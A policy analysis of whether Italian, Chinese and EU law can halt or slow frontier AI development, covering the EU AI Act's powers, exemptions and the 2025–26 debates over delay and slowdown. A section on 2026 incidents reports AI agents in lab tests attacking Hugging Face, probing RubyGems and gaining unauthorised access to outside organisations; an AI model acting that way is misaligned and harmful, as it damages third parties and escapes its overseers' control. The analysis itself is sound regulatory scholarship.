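Chinese regulators can keep a product from launching, whereas Italy's authority had to act against one already in use. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in effect since 15 August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it seriously breaches the rules or refuses to correct a breach. They can also have foreign services blocked. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the internet regulator may take down public services that have not completed the filing, and app stores must check for the filing before listing a service.

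Companies file with the national regulator if they offer their own model, and go through a simpler local registration if their application calls a model already on file. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these are not counts of models or companies. The totals also cover only successful filings and registrations, so they don't show how many services the regulators turned away.

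Figures for how long approval takes are scarce. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average in their city to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had completed 216 filings by then, more than anywhere else in the country, and it offers companies one-to-one guidance, so its average may not hold elsewhere. Large foreign companies go through the process too. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026) reported that Apple received approval in July 2026 to offer its AI features on iPhones and registered them for tablets and laptops in November, with the rollout due in December.

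Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI, including for research, without providing it to the mainland public. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises in *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) that a tool used only by a company's own staff is therefore outside these rules in principle, though data protection law still applies. It is unclear whether the rules cover services sold to other businesses. Some lawyers think a closed group of named customers is not "the public", while others think a standard product sold to any business that wants it probably is provided to the public.

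Although the rules were still called "interim" in late 2026, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement had intensified that year, partly because of new requirements to label AI-generated content. In the first phase of one campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is many times the number of filed services. Some of the products may have had a filing, but many companies were evidently releasing products without following the rules. Separate rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect in July. A general AI law was still in preparation, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that the government intended to speed it up.

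### Aguirre's argument and its limits

In September 2023, six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* paraphrased Aguirre as saying that China's approval process for products such as chatbots proves governments can slow the release of AI if they want to. He acknowledged that China's regulation also had implications for surveillance.

The Interim Measures were only about five weeks old at the time, so he had little evidence beyond their existence. Later events support him up to a point. A company cannot lawfully launch a chatbot for the Chinese public on the day it is ready, and a wait of two months matters when competitors release new models several times a year. But although the process delays each product, the number of services reaching the public has kept growing. Companies completed 446 national filings in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry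 expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the regulator's totals imply another 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

His argument is also about release, while the letter he helped organise called for a halt to training. There is no sign that either country's rules stopped anyone from training a more capable model.

In Italy, ChatGPT ran on two models that OpenAI had already trained, GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for subscribers. The authority suspended a service that the letter would have left on the market, and it did not order OpenAI to stop work on a successor. Its conditions addressed training data, but OpenAI could meet them with notices, opt-out forms and a different legal basis.

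Data protection law might still halt training if a regulator found that no legal basis covered the mass collection of personal data from the internet, and banned the practice. A developer that could not separate Europeans' data from the rest might then have to stop a training run. This is probably the best argument that the GDPR contains something like a power to halt development. But such a ban would depend on the data, regardless of the model's capabilities. A developer could train a larger model on data it was allowed to use, and OpenAI told the Italian authority that it already excluded websites with large volumes of personal data. The Court of Rome's judgment leaves the question open.

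China's rules require providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and, in most cases, obtain consent for personal information. The rules do not limit a model's size or abilities, and other articles encourage innovation in algorithms and chips, the sharing of computing resources and the opening of public data for training. Companies under the registration regime evidently expect to keep scaling up. In September 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls this far larger than what is common today. The export controls that the newspaper describes would restrict the transfer abroad of core technology for some of the largest models. Exporters already have to register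 such transfers, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Neither measure prevents a company from training a model in China.

A company could obey both a halt to training and either country's rules. The only possible conflict is with Article 13 of China's Interim Measures, which requires providers to keep their services safe, stable and continuous. Companies might breach it if a moratorium required them to withdraw existing products, but most proposals would leave those running.

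The Italian case is better evidence than the Chinese one that existing law can work quickly. The authority acted ten days after the bug, and OpenAI complied almost at once. But the case involved only one national authority and one cooperative company, and OpenAI needed only 17 days to meet the conditions for resuming.

The legal grounds would be a bigger obstacle to using these laws against dangerous capabilities. The Italian authority objected to the handling of personal data, false statements about people and the exposure of children to unsuitable answers. The Chinese rules require content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid discrimination and infringing other people's rights. A far more capable model could satisfy both sets of rules if its developer published the right notices, checked users' ages and filtered out forbidden content.

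China may add rules aimed at AI systems themselves. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (November 2026) summarised reports of planned safety standards for both development and deployment, motivated partly by concern that AI could escape human control. The reports gave no date for the standards and did not say whether they would allow a regulator to stop a training run.

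## What the EU AI Act can stop and what it leaves alone

Unlike Italy's order against ChatGPT and China's registration rules, the EU AI Act takes account of how capable a model is. Its heaviest duties for model makers fall on those with the most capable models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate these companies, fine them and make them withdraw a model from the European market. No article expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act binds a developer at all before it releases a model.

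### Banned practices

Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans outright. According to the European Commission's guidance, they include certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring, predictive policing based solely on profiling, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education. These bans have no end date, and Article 99 reserves the Act's highest fines for them, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

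The bans apply to the purposes for which people sell, deploy or use a system. Software that reads emotions may be unlawful when an employer uses it to monitor staff, but lawful when it serves a medical or safety purpose. Nothing in the article depends on a model's size or ability, so a company could train the largest model in history without breaching it. The article affects development indirectly. The Commission thinks the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require developers to build safeguards into AI agents, which are systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks.

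### Duties that start at 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 53, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They have more duties if the model carries "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*).

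Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because they have many users or access to powerful tools, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission.

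The threshold does not set the cap that some campaigners want on computing power used for training, but the EU already has a unit of measurement and an authority that receives the notifications.

Article 52 requires notification "within two weeks after that requirement is met or it becomes known" that the model will meet it. Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the second condition. Developers have to plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the requirement.

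Article 55 adds four duties for makers of these models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article's text, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces the part on incidents.

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
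- They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that may stem from the model's development.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation or when a developer must abandon a model. It requires much less than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard of the 2023 pause letter.

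### What the Commission can order

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Commission's powers as an escalating sequence. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary.

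Article 93 comes last and matters most for a moratorium. As the European Commission's *Article 93* sets it out, the Commission may request a company to do any of the following:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 makes companies outside the EU appoint a representative there);
- mitigate a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
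- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Article 101 allows a fine for refusing a request. The third option can stop a company from supplying a model in the EU, but the company can still keep the model, run it on its own computers, sell it elsewhere and train the next one.

The second option is less clear. Article 55 treats development as a possible source of systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that suspending a dangerous training run would mitigate that risk, though it would have to evaluate the model first. The company would surely reply that legislators who listed withdrawal and recall would also have listed a halt to training if they had wanted one, and that seems the better reading.

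A company could also agree to be bound. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission may "make those commitments binding". On its face, this could cover a promise to pause training, which would make that company's voluntary pause enforceable. This depends on the company making the offer, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it.

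Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The percentage is lower than the GDPR's 4%, but the Commission imposes these fines itself, so the dispute over which country's authority was in charge that undid Italy's fine against OpenAI could not arise in the same form.

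The Commission has few people to do this. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to show companies how they could meet Articles 53 and 55. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for makers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not.

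Signing the Code doesn't give a company immunity or, according to the Commission's questions and answers, a presumption of compliance. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. According to Tech Policy Press, complying with the Act's rules produces test results, safety frameworks, reports on each model, and incident reports with deadlines that vary by severity.

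The safety chapter also comes closer to a conditional pause than anything in the Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks, if necessary by keeping the model off the market. But each signatory writes its own criteria, so a company with lax criteria may never have to stop, and a company that dislikes the commitment can decline to sign.

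### Whether the Act binds before release

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, as Arab48 (2026) reported in October. If so, they apply during training. Her opponents can cite two exemptions, a definition and a recital:

- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before those systems or models reach the market or enter service.
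- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, leaves out those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Recital 25, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, applies the pre-market exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" as well, so a company does not lose it by intending to sell the result.

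*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market". The Act's definition of a provider supports this reading, because it covers someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, says the Act applies slightly earlier, from internal deployment, which still leaves training and fine-tuning outside the Act.

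The Commission's best reply, in its questions and answers, was that certain duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models that companies intend to market. Its examples were the duties to notify, to document training and testing, and to mitigate risks stemming from development. It also expected companies to start discussions with the AI Office "early in the development phase".

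These examples are not equally convincing. There is a good case that the notification duty applies before release, because requiring notice when a developer learns that a model *will* cross the threshold makes little sense unless the duty can arise before training ends. Article 55's reference to development is weaker evidence. A company could comply with it after release by assessing the risks that the model's development created, so it need not imply an earlier duty. The documentation duty is also inconclusive, because a company can keep records during training and not have to give them to the regulator until later.

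Virkkunen herself put the point more narrowly in Dublin on 14 October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), she said that the risk duties apply to all advanced models placed on the European market, whether the provider is based in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco. This can be compatible with a life-cycle view, because the rules may cover a model's early development once the model is on the market or on its way there. It does not help much with a model that nobody outside the company has ever used.

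Her spokesman, Thomas Regnier, has offered another criterion. He said that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through cyberattacks, as AFP reported in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* Article 2(8) does not appear to contain that condition. It does make an exception for "testing in real world conditions", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy shows, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, not for tests that escape by accident. Regnier's criterion also means that, if the Act starts to apply only when control is lost, nobody can enforce precautions before that happens.

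Some of the people who wrote the Act disagree with the Commission. Brando Benifei led the European Parliament's work on it and in 2023 promised rules that would cover development as well as deployment. In September 2026, he and three other members said that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing, and that this left people and companies in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. Benifei therefore reads the Act the same way as lawyers who rely on the exemption, although he wants to end it.

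### The agent incidents of 2026

Two sets of incidents have since given the Commission a case to argue. OpenAI disclosed the first in July, when it said that agents from an internal test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI reported in August that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

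Days later Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that versions of its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*, the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet, and said that Claude had neither escaped nor deliberately tried to. One of the models was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to a limited number of partners.

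Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face incident, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that it had to, but that similar future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI's obligation probably depended on which models were involved. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released, so OpenAI was the provider of a model involved in the incident. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger claim to the exemption, although the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, likewise warned that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

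The meaning of "serious incident" is also unsettled. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another episode, in which its agents targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. Independent researchers revealed the episode and claimed that the agents had looked for weaknesses to exploit. OpenAI said it could not confirm that claim and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly.

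OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. Its report says that in late May a team noticed models reaching the internet, and that after another alert in June staff decided to let the test continue. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act against model makers in May and June. Even with its present powers, it would have needed to know about the test and then persuade a court that Article 93 covers an unreleased model.

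The Commission's enforcement has gone through several steps since then:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials confirm that they are in talks with both companies |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| Late August | It sends its first requests for information, about safety to some 10 companies and about copyright to some 20 |
| October | It asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
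| 24 November | It receives their replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that it plans formal investigations |
| 6 December | No investigation has opened; it is still assessing the replies |

In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, Virkkunen gave the numbers of companies and said that Chinese firms were among them. The safety requests, which were not accusations, covered external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The AI Office wanted more from OpenAI and Anthropic than the documents they had volunteered. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the two firms had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's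 *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, which also gives the date of the replies.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter, who said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. They acknowledged the research exemption but thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The latest report, Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

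The theory that Bloomberg's sources described is cleverer than claiming that the Act governs all testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, and Article 55 obliges them to assess the risks of those models. If a released model behaves dangerously in a test, the Commission can argue that the company misjudged the risks of a product Europeans were already using. This argument would work quite well for GPT-5.6 Sol but less well for OpenAI's unreleased model. For Mythos 5, it may depend on whether giving a few partners access put the model on the EU market. Winning a case on these grounds would leave open whether the Act covers purely internal models.

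### A training run at 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a firm in Paris is training its first model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. It plans to sell the model across the EU and has released nothing so far. The run lasts 100 days at a steady rate, so it passes 10^25 FLOP on day 10.

Article 5 does not affect the run, because training a model is not one of the practices it prohibits. If the Commission is right, however, the firm would have to notify it by day 24 at the latest, and in practice much earlier. If the firm fixed its computing budget 60 days before the start, it knew then that the model would cross the threshold, and the two-week notification period ended 46 days before training began.

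The Commission would also expect the firm to keep records for Article 53 and to assess and mitigate risks from development under Article 55. On the opposing reading, the firm has no obligations to the regulator yet. It is not a "provider", because it has placed nothing on the market, and its half-trained model is a prototype, which the definition of general-purpose models excludes. A careful firm would notify the Commission and keep the records anyway, because selling the model will require both.

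The Commission probably could not order the run stopped, because there is nothing to withdraw or recall. It could try to evaluate the model under Article 92 and then request a suspension as a mitigation measure, but the firm could contest the evaluation, the request and the claim that it is a provider. The Commission can credibly threaten to keep the finished model off the European market. That might be enough to end the run if the firm depends on European customers, but a firm that sells mainly in America or Asia might carry on.

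The fine would not deter the firm much either. With no products, it has little or no turnover, so its maximum fine is €15 million. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, one ten times as large costs hundreds of millions at the same price per operation. By contrast, an established company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and it already has models on the market about which the Commission can demand information.

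The firm's position changes when training ends and staff start using the model. Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal use, but according to the Commission's questions and answers, the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. If the Paris firm builds the finished model into a system and puts that system into service for its own engineers, the model would therefore count as placed on the market under the Act, months before any customer sees it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, internal use also counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A firm that did the same in California, with no effect in Europe, could argue that it had not put the system into service in the EU.

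### A training freeze, a release halt and a ban on superintelligence

| Demand | Closest provision in the Act | Could the Commission order it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on training | Notification above 10^25 FLOP (Article 52); mitigation of risks from development (Article 55) | No express power; a doubtful argument from "mitigation measures" |
| Halt to releases | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Yes for a particular model in the EU; no power to halt all releases at once |
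| Ban on superintelligence | Bans on listed practices (Article 5) | No; the EU would have to amend the Act |

A company could comply with any of these and with the Act. They differ in how much they would add to the Act and how they would affect its enforcement.

A training freeze would add the most to the Act, because the Act is weakest during training. The Act's duties would still apply to models already on the market, and the small AI Office might have time to evaluate them. But a freeze on training alone would not stop companies from testing models they have already trained. OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, and a training freeze that began that week would not have stopped the evaluation. To cover such incidents, a moratorium would also have to pause risky internal tests or require containment for them.

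A release halt seems to fit the Act best, since the Commission can already keep a model off the market. But a general halt on releases could weaken European supervision. Companies would keep their newest models in-house, where the research exemption is strongest and outside regulators would have less right to see them. Something similar has already happened with Mythos. The American government heavily restricted its distribution abroad, and AFP reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency could test it only after months of negotiations. A release halt would protect the public from new products but would not cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents occurred.

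Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can cite Article 5 as proof that the EU is willing to prohibit some AI outright. The Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk on its own, but a new prohibition requires legislation. It would also have to be a different kind of rule, because it would ban systems for what they are able to do, while every existing ban covers something people do with AI, such as scoring citizens or reading employees' emotions. Evaluations under Article 92 could provide some evidence of a model's capabilities, but only after the model exists, which is too late for people who want to prevent it from being built.

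## Two requests to Europe: delay the law, or slow the technology

The AI Act's duties begin on dates that legislators can change. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked the European Commission to postpone the law for two years. In September 2026 the Commission had to respond to a call from Amodei, supported by the heads of OpenAI and xAI, for AI companies to slow their progress. Both times, the Commission's spokesman first gave much the same answer, that the law applied. Legislation later gave the companies part of the delay they wanted, but the call for a slowdown has so far led only to a speech and an invitation to talks.

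### The campaign to stop the clock

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the companies' letter on 3 July 2025. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, as well as two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which they said would hold back European AI companies and keep other industries from using AI at the scale needed to compete globally. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" to give companies time to prepare and legislators time to simplify the rules.

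The request covered the duties for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, which were a month away. The signatories had a fair complaint about the general-purpose duties, because the Code of Practice had been due in May and still hadn't appeared.

Poland had also raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting in June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. A trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple was lobbying for a relaxed approach.

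Olson (2025), in *Europe's AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop*, pointed out that technology leaders had asked for a pause in AI development two years earlier and that European executives were now asking the regulator for a pause. The companies wanted the law delayed until its guidance was ready, much as the Future of Life Institute had wanted AI development paused until the law caught up.

Regnier refused on the Commission's behalf the next day. He said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. The IAPP reported that he based the refusal on the Commission's legal obligation to keep to the Act's deadlines. That was a sound reason, because the Commission cannot suspend a regulation by announcement. It can only propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council must then adopt.

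The Commission did not rule out every delay, though. Another spokesperson said that "all options" remained open for the omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws planned for later that year. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission had ruled out a general grace period "at this stage". heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported that Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to postpone anything, and would consider a delay only if the Code was not ready in time.

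### Objections to a delay

On 9 July, 52 organisations and experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). They included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and AlgorithmWatch, which in 2023 had asked for rules on general-purpose AI. The full text, 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), makes several separate arguments.

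- Nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.
- Even "targeted changes" could grow. The Commission's first omnibus had weakened the EU's corporate sustainability laws well beyond its stated aim, according to the signatories.
- The companies blamed missing technical standards, but industry was mainly responsible for the delay in writing them. The signatories gave no source for this.
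- The Act was already losing support structures. The Commission had not set up the Advisory Forum that Article 67 requires, and it had withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

The withdrawal matters for the older dispute about the pause letter. In March 2023, critics were telling the letter's signatories that regulation was on its way, and the liability directive was among the EU initiatives that the Future of Life Institute had supported by then. The EU later adopted the AI Act but never adopted the directive.

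Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, objected for a different reason. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, was a reply to Mario Draghi, the Italian economist whose work on European competitiveness the companies had cited. Draghi had also called for a pause. Schrepel shared his worry about the Act but thought a pause would leave its faults in place. He argued that legislators had organised the Act around the uses of AI and then had to add rules based on capabilities when ChatGPT appeared. He expected technology to break the design again. The Act has no system for continuously monitoring its effects, and amending its technical details is slow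 and often political.

Schrepel proposed that the law should require machine-readable data on its results and set thresholds that would trigger a revision, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies. The companies could reply that they wanted time to simplify the Act, but simpler rules can go out of date just as quickly, and nothing in their letter would make the Act easier to revise. Schrepel's argument also applies to halts in AI development, because a six-month pause in training that ended without new safety rules would have postponed the problem in much the same way.

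### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The Commission included a delay in its omnibus proposals after all. The resulting amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not suspend the whole Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on listed practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
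| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies had asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for the first group of high-risk systems, 12 for the second, and none for general-purpose models. The law also became stricter by adding a ban, from December 2026, on applications that let users make sexualised deepfakes. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* lists this ban among the restrictions that had not yet taken effect.

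The best defence of the postponement is that companies could not yet know how to comply. The Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and companies rely on technical standards to work out how to meet them. The European Digital SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter on behalf of smaller technology firms, warned that most of these standards were late and would not be finished before the duties began. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to make a careful guess, but small ones might guess wrong or leave the market.

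The changes fit this defence quite well. Legislators delayed the duties that lacked standards, but not those for model makers, who had the Code of Practice. If legislators had simply given the companies what they wanted, they would have delayed both.

The defence has a weakness, however. If late standards can delay a law, and the companies it covers help to write those standards, the companies can gain time by working slowly. The 52 signatories did not prove that this had happened, but the incentive exists. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, went further and accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). Missing standards and effective lobbying could both have contributed to the delay. If the standards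 are ready by December 2027 and companies still obtain another delay, the technical explanation will look much weaker.

### The request to slow down

On 14 September 2026, reporters in Brussels asked Regnier about Amodei's proposal to slow the development of the most capable models, and whether the Commission wanted development to go faster or slower. Regnier chose neither. He said the EU supported innovation provided that it fully complied with the AI Act, which the Commission was applying and under which it had sent its first requests for information. Compliance was mandatory, he said, and companies had to prove that their services were safe for Europeans to use. According to Politis, he left it to companies to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models.

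He also said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal. According to Politis, he added that the Commission would not enter into such bilateral discussions, while Ekonomist reports only that he would not comment on them. Ekonomist's version is more plausible, given what the Commission's president announced two days later.

Regnier was firm about products but said little about development. Amodei was asking how quickly companies should build more capable models, and much of that work happens before anyone in Europe can use the result. Citing the Act answers Amodei only if the Act governs development, which its drafters dispute. Regnier also made the Act sound stricter than it is. Article 55 sets no level of safety that companies must prove.

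In her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sided with the call to slow the technology. She warned that coming models would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments and the danger of models that help to build better versions of themselves. She told members that the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

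The Reuters report in Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) says von der Leyen backed a "pause". Her own words were "slow down" and "pace the frontier", so she endorsed pacing, which lets training continue. She proposed inviting the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could support what they were already doing. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its official list of initiatives from the speech, lists this alongside work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Neither item would oblige a company to slow down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) observed that she answered a warning about hacking with partnerships and a meeting, for which she gave no date.

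Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale" in von der Leyen's speech, Soares and Jahangir reported. Vranken thought it ironic to praise guardrails after weakening them. In the speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) also said that the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were reducing administrative burdens by around €17 billion a year. Members of the European Parliament gave her a mixed response, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

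### Whether the two answers conflict

Regnier and von der Leyen differed on whether the AI Act was enough. Regnier treated compliance as the answer to the question about speed. Von der Leyen called the Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails but wanted companies to do something it does not require, which implies that she thought compliance alone would leave some of the danger in place. Their positions on the law were still compatible, because a company could slow its research while meeting every duty in the Act.

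Their jobs may explain the difference, since a spokesman describes existing law and a president may want more than it provides. But the Commission also enforces the law, and its strongest power is to keep a dangerous model off the European market. ZDFheute reported that nobody in Brussels was currently discussing such a step. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. So while von der Leyen supported restraint by American companies, the Commission may have been holding back for fear of the American government. A market ban, however, applies to a particular model and could not have produced the general slowdown that Amodei proposed.

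### What came of the invitation

No public account of the promised meeting with the laboratories seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission did exchange letters with OpenAI and Anthropic during the autumn, but these were about the agent incidents and its enforcement of the Act. The Commission has therefore obtained written answers from two of the companies through the binding law, but no announced result from the voluntary talks.

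The closest thing to the talks was a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, their first in-depth discussion of AI. Two outsiders took part: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research contributed to modern AI, joined the session on AI's effects on society, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, joined the one on competitiveness. Mensch runs a European company and had signed the 2025 letter asking for the clock-stop, so his presence hardly amounts to the meeting with the main frontier laboratories that von der Leyen had promised.

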